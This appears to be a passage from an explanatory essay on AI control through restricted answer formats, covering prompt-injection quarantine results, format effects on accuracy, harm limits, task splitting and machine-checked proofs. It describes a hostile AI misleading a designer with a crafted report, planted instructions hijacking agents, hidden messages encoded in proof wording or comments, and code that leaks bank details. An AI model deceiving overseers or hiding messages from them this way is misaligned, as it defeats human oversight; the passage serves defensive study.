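Restricting the answers did not measurably reduce the performance of the shopping and scheduling agents, which gained three tasks in 500 and one in 100. The bug-fixing agent fell from 123 successes to 81.

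Jacob and colleagues attribute this loss to the bug reports, which explain faults in ordinary language. Suppose a user writes that dates before 1900 appear with a two-digit year and should have four digits. The quarantined model can pass on "incorrect conversion between data representations" and lines 40 to 58 of file 212, but not that the year should have four digits. The main model then has to guess what the correct output looks like. A shopping agent needs the wording less, because a score of 8 out of 10 already contains most of what matters in a review.

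Even the restricted bug fixer has far more freedom than an answer list allows. In a project with 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each, a message that names three places in the code carries about 108 bits, including the choice of plan, compared with 1.58 bits for the clerk's answer. The main model also writes the fix as free text, which is reasonable only because Jacob and colleagues distrust the bug report and not the model. With an untrusted model, programmers would have to do most of the work themselves by writing several candidate fixes for the model to choose from. The 45% therefore doesn't show how well a short list would do.

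The zeros in the last column mean only that no attack made an agent follow a planted instruction, such as creating an extra file. A false bug report can still send the agent to the wrong part of the code, and a seller who writes enough fake reviews can raise the median. The success rates also leave out the effort of designing the messages. Jacob and colleagues had to test extensively on a separate set of bugs before settling on theirs.

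### Whether the format makes answers less accurate

Developers often require language models to reply in a fixed format such as JSON, which labels each piece of data so that a program can read it. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) was an early report that such requirements make models worse at reasoning. Later researchers have disagreed about the size and cause of the loss.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six models with downloadable weights on problems in maths, science and logic, asking for answers in four layouts. Across 144 comparisons with free text, the models did significantly worse with the layout in 72 and significantly better in four. Most of the loss appeared when the prompt asked for a layout, even without software enforcing it. Three recent commercial models did no worse on average when the prompt asked for a layout, but one of them, GPT-5.4-nano,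 did very badly when software enforced layouts other than JSON.

The loss may depend on how close a model is to the limit of its ability. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% on hard maths problems with or without JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to use JSON. On harder competition problems, even Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, or seven answers in 133. Lee and colleagues saw no loss for Haiku on maths, probably because their set-up was different. Fan's instructions made the model restate the problem, list the known values and verify each step, all in JSON, and much of Haiku's loss came from running out of space. Fan also cites a study that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 cases.

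An answer list doesn't require that form-filling. The model can reason freely and then answer with one word, and reasoning first matters much more than the layout. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini, an older model, to reply only by filling in a form, it wrote no reasoning beforehand and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. When Haiku reasoned freely and filled in the JSON afterwards, it recovered about 80% of the accuracy it had lost.

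*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why forcing an immediate answer can make a language model less accurate. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token it writes, so if its first token has to be "yes" or "no", it gets only one round of calculation before answering. Assuming a conjecture that most specialists believe, one round is too little for some problems, such as working out whether any route leads from one address to another in a large network of one-way streets. Each token of reasoning adds a round and can store a result, such as the next street reached. Given enough room, a model can in principle carry out any step-by-step procedure. Hiding the reasoning from the clerk, as the council's program does, therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, but a rule against reasoning could reduce it a lot.

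Once the reasoning is finished, restricting the final answer can't reduce accuracy as long as the right answer is on the list. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove this. Let p be the probability that the model gives the right answer, and Z the total probability of everything the software permits. After the software strikes out the rest, the right answer has probability

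p / Z ≥ p, because Z is at most 1.

For an answer of several tokens, Z is a product with one factor for each token. Restricting the answers raised the probability of the clerk's "B" from 5% to 50% in the earlier example, which helps if "B" is right. Part of such a gain is only apparent, because the proof counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong. But in tests on joining the last letters of several names, ruling out answers of the wrong length also turned some wrong answers into right ones, and accuracy rose by up to 17.4%.

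If the list of permitted answers omits the right one, the model cannot give it. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) reports an example from Banerjee and colleagues' method, which limits the mathematical operations a model can write. Some problems required rounding, which the method did not permit. A method that left the reasoning free and restricted only the final answer did up to 32% better.

A council should test the format on the model it means to use, since *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing a format lowered one model's score by 1.2 percentage points, another's by 4.4 and a third's by 25.3. It should also test the wording of the options. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a large model was right at least 96% of the time when it chose option A or B to say which of two things caused the other. It did far worse when it had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the first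 was a real cause of the second. Two smaller models answered "yes" only 11% and 20% of the time, even after the researchers showed each model its own correct choice written as a sentence.

### What a limit on harm costs

Even when the format does no damage, limiting the harm a model can do often limits how much it can help. Fudenberg and Liang calculate how much help the designer gives up when the AI advising on treatment may be honest or hostile. Suppose 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating someone who needs it scores +1, treating someone who doesn't scores −1, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. Without the AI, treating everybody would average 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the designer treats nobody and gets 0.

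The designer now tells the AI which patients carry a certain gene, but doesn't know how the gene relates to the treatment. The 40% of patients who carry it are exactly the ones who need treatment. An honest AI reports this, the designer treats them, and the average is +0.4. A hostile AI reports that nobody with the gene needs treatment and that two-thirds of the others do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, the share of patients the designer already knew needed treatment, so the report raises no suspicion. The designer treats the 60% without the gene, none of whom need it, and the average is −0.6.

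The designer can reduce the possible harm by choosing a rarer attribute.

| What the AI can tell apart | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 1% of patients from the other 99% | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Just under 20% from the rest | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 40% from the other 60% | +0.40 | −0.60 |

When only 1% of patients have the attribute, the other 99% are protected, because a hostile AI would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, and the designer knows that only 40% of all patients do. If 20% have the attribute, this protection fails, because the 40% who need treatment could all be among the remaining 80% and make up half of them.

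If the designer gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α, the 40% attribute is worth 0.4 − α and the 20% attribute is worth 0.2 − 0.4α. The designer should use the 40% attribute if α is below a third, the 20% attribute if α is between a third and a half, and no AI if α is above a half. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* also concludes that it can be rational to delegate particular kinds of problem to a misaligned AI.

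A worst-case analysis limits the acceptable loss instead of giving it a weight. If the designer will accept an average loss of at most 0.1, the attribute can single out only 10% of patients, and the best case falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The restriction then gives up three-quarters of the possible benefit. In a revision from April 2026, Fudenberg and Liang let the designer cap the share of patients treated. With a cap of 40%, the worst case for the common attribute improves from −0.6 to −0.4, and the best case stays at 0.4. But any gain in the best case still comes with an equal loss in the worst case.

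That exchange rate is one for one because a wrong treatment does as much harm as the right one does good. If doctors could stop the treatment after a day, a mistake would do less harm, and the same limit on harm would allow more of the benefit. A designer should therefore try to change the actions before shortening the list of allowed answers.

### Short answers that lead people to check less

An honest, accurate answer can still make decisions worse if it is too coarse and people check less because of it. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who can't tell three types of patient apart without tests.

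| Type of patient | Share | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 10% | +3 |
| Mildly ill | 30% | +1 |
| Would be harmed by the treatment | 60% | −3 |

Not treating is worth 0, so a doctor who always knew the type would average 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6. Without AI, the doctor orders tests as long as they seem worth their cost. The treatment decisions then average 0.364 and the tests cost 0.244.

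Now an AI tells the doctor, always correctly, whether each patient is severely ill. After a "yes", the doctor treats, which contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to the average. After a "no", two-thirds of the remaining patients would be harmed by treatment, so treating them all would average 1/3 − 2 = −1.67. Further tests no longer seem worth the money, so the doctor sends these patients home. The average is now 0.300, 17.6% lower than without the AI. The doctor is better off without the expense of tests, but the mildly ill patients whom the tests would have found go untreated.

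Chen, Lin and Huang prove that an honest signal can't reduce the quality of decisions in this way when there are two possible situations, such as a patient having a disease or not, but it can when there are three. In another of their examples, with four categories of patient, a two-valued signal draws the doctor's attention away from serious cases and towards routine ones, and decision quality falls by 0.6%. They assume throughout that the doctor knows how reliable the AI is and reasons perfectly. With a hostile model the loss could be larger, because a severely ill patient who received a false "no" would be sent home without the tests that might have shown the answer was wrong.

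Adding "mildly ill" to the list would raise the average to 0.6 if the AI could always recognise such patients. But Chen, Lin and Huang show that as advice becomes more informative, quality can fall before it rises. A more reliable remedy is to require the same tests whatever the AI answers. An honest answer then adds to what the doctor learns from the tests, but the hospital saves no money on them.

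### The objection that the best work is open-ended

People who doubt that anyone will use restricted AI for important work argue that nobody can list in advance the possible results of the most valuable tasks, such as writing a program, inventing a drug or running a business. Someone who could write out the options would have finished most of the job. They also argue that taking away a model's power to harm takes away nearly all its power to help, because a model becomes more useful as it goes from answering "yes" or "no" to writing paragraphs, holding conversations and acting as an agent with tools. A company that stops at "yes" and "no" would lose its customers to one that doesn't. Since all the companies know this, the doubters expect that none of them will stop there, and that the restrictions will protect nobody because they won't be used.

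The results for bug fixing suggest how strong the commercial pressure could be. Let v be the value of a repaired bug, h the harm from a successful attack, and a the share of bug reports that contain one. A company that cares only about its own income will prefer the unrestricted agent if

0.683v − 0.989ah > 0.450v,

which means that ah is less than about 0.236v. If one report in 1,000 contains an attack, restriction pays only when a successful attack costs the company more than 236 repaired bugs are worth. The theft of a customer database could easily cost that much, but the company has less reason to care if its customers bear the loss.

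The objection seems right for work like this, where it is strongest. But help and harm are not as hard to separate as it implies, since the shopping and scheduling agents became much harder to hijack without becoming less useful. Some users also face more competition than others. A software company may lose its customers to a faster rival, but a town won't lose its library because a neighbouring town lets an AI write its building contracts.

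One reply is to let agents do the open-ended work and use a restricted model to watch them. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, a researcher developing an AI predictor without goals of its own accepts that there is demand for agents. The researcher proposes that the predictor estimate how likely each of an agent's actions is to cause harm, so that software can block the dangerous ones. The agent would keep most of its usefulness. But the proposal depends on a predictor that people can trust, because the agent will carry out any action the predictor wrongly rates as safe, and nobody will have checked in advance what that action could lead to.

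### Splitting large tasks

Another reply is that people can divide a large task into questions that each have a list of allowed answers. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposed building broad abilities from narrow AI specialists, such as theorem provers and computer chip designers, that exchange results in fixed technical formats. Drexler mentioned engineering teams and market economies as precedents.

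Suppose a council wants a ten-year plan for heating its 40 buildings. It could ask an untrusted model to write the plan, or its engineers could prepare four options for each building, such as a new boiler, a heat pump, better insulation or no change, and have the model choose one. The engineers would check the 160 options and then the combined cost and the load on the electricity supply. The council would get most of a plan, but it would miss any idea that involves several buildings, such as using waste heat from the swimming pool to warm the school next door, unless an engineer had already thought of it.

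The engineers also have to divide the task themselves, which Drexler describes as a specialty in its own right. If the untrusted model divides it, the model is writing the options again. Safe answers can also add up to a dangerous plan, as when two oracles each supply half of a message. Drexler likewise warns that risky systems can come from safe components. Splitting a task therefore works best when the parts have little effect on one another or when somebody can check the whole.

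### Proofs that nobody has to read

For some tasks, a computer can check an AI model's entire answer, however long it is. For example, mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If a model wrote a Lean proof of ten million lines, a person working full time would need about 15 years to read it at ten seconds a line. But a program called a proof checker can test every line and report only whether the proof is correct.

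People could use a checker like this to get an answer of one bit from an untrusted model.

1. They write the statement they want proved in Lean, and make sure it means what they intend.
2. The model writes a proof of any length on an isolated computer.
3. The checker tests every step, and rejects any proof that relies on an assumption of its own.
4. People see "accepted" or "rejected", and software deletes the proof.

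The model has complete freedom in step 2, so the restriction doesn't reduce its ability to find a proof. If the checker works, even a hostile model can't get a false statement accepted. The worst it can do is withhold a proof, which leaves people knowing what they knew before, as long as they don't take "rejected" to mean that the statement is false.

The remaining risks are in the statement and the checker. If somebody defines a term wrongly in step 1, the model may prove a different statement from the one intended, but the statement is short enough for several people to review word by word. A fault in the checker is harder to rule out, so it helps to use several checkers written by different people. A Lean file can also contain programs that run while the computer processes it, so the computer has to stay isolated until the check is over.

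When a proof fails under this restriction, the mathematician sees only "rejected" and can't tell how close the model came, so they can't suggest a better approach.

People who read the proof are receiving free text from the model. If the model could choose between two equivalent wordings on each of the ten million lines, both of which the checker would accept, it could encode a message of ten million bits, or about 1.25 million characters. It could write a message even more easily in comments, because the checker ignores them. An untrusted model could add a comment claiming that some step in the proof also shows a bank's encryption to be secure, and a reader impressed by the theorem might believe it.

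Reading the proof doesn't change whether the theorem is true, but it ends the assurance that people received only one bit. Software can delete the comments and replace every name with a number, but the model still chooses which intermediate results to prove and in what order. However, mathematicians value proofs for their methods as well as their conclusions, and if they see only "accepted", they don't learn those methods or why the theorem is true.

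A checker can also test a program against a *specification*, an exact statement of what the program must do. In this case people can't delete the model's work, because a program is useful only if they run it. Suppose a council has an untrusted model write its payroll software and a proof that everyone receives the right pay. If the specification covers only pay, the checker will accept a program that pays everyone correctly and also sends their bank details to a stranger. The council could add a rule against network connections, or run the program on a computer that has none, but someone would still have to think of everything else that payroll software should never do.
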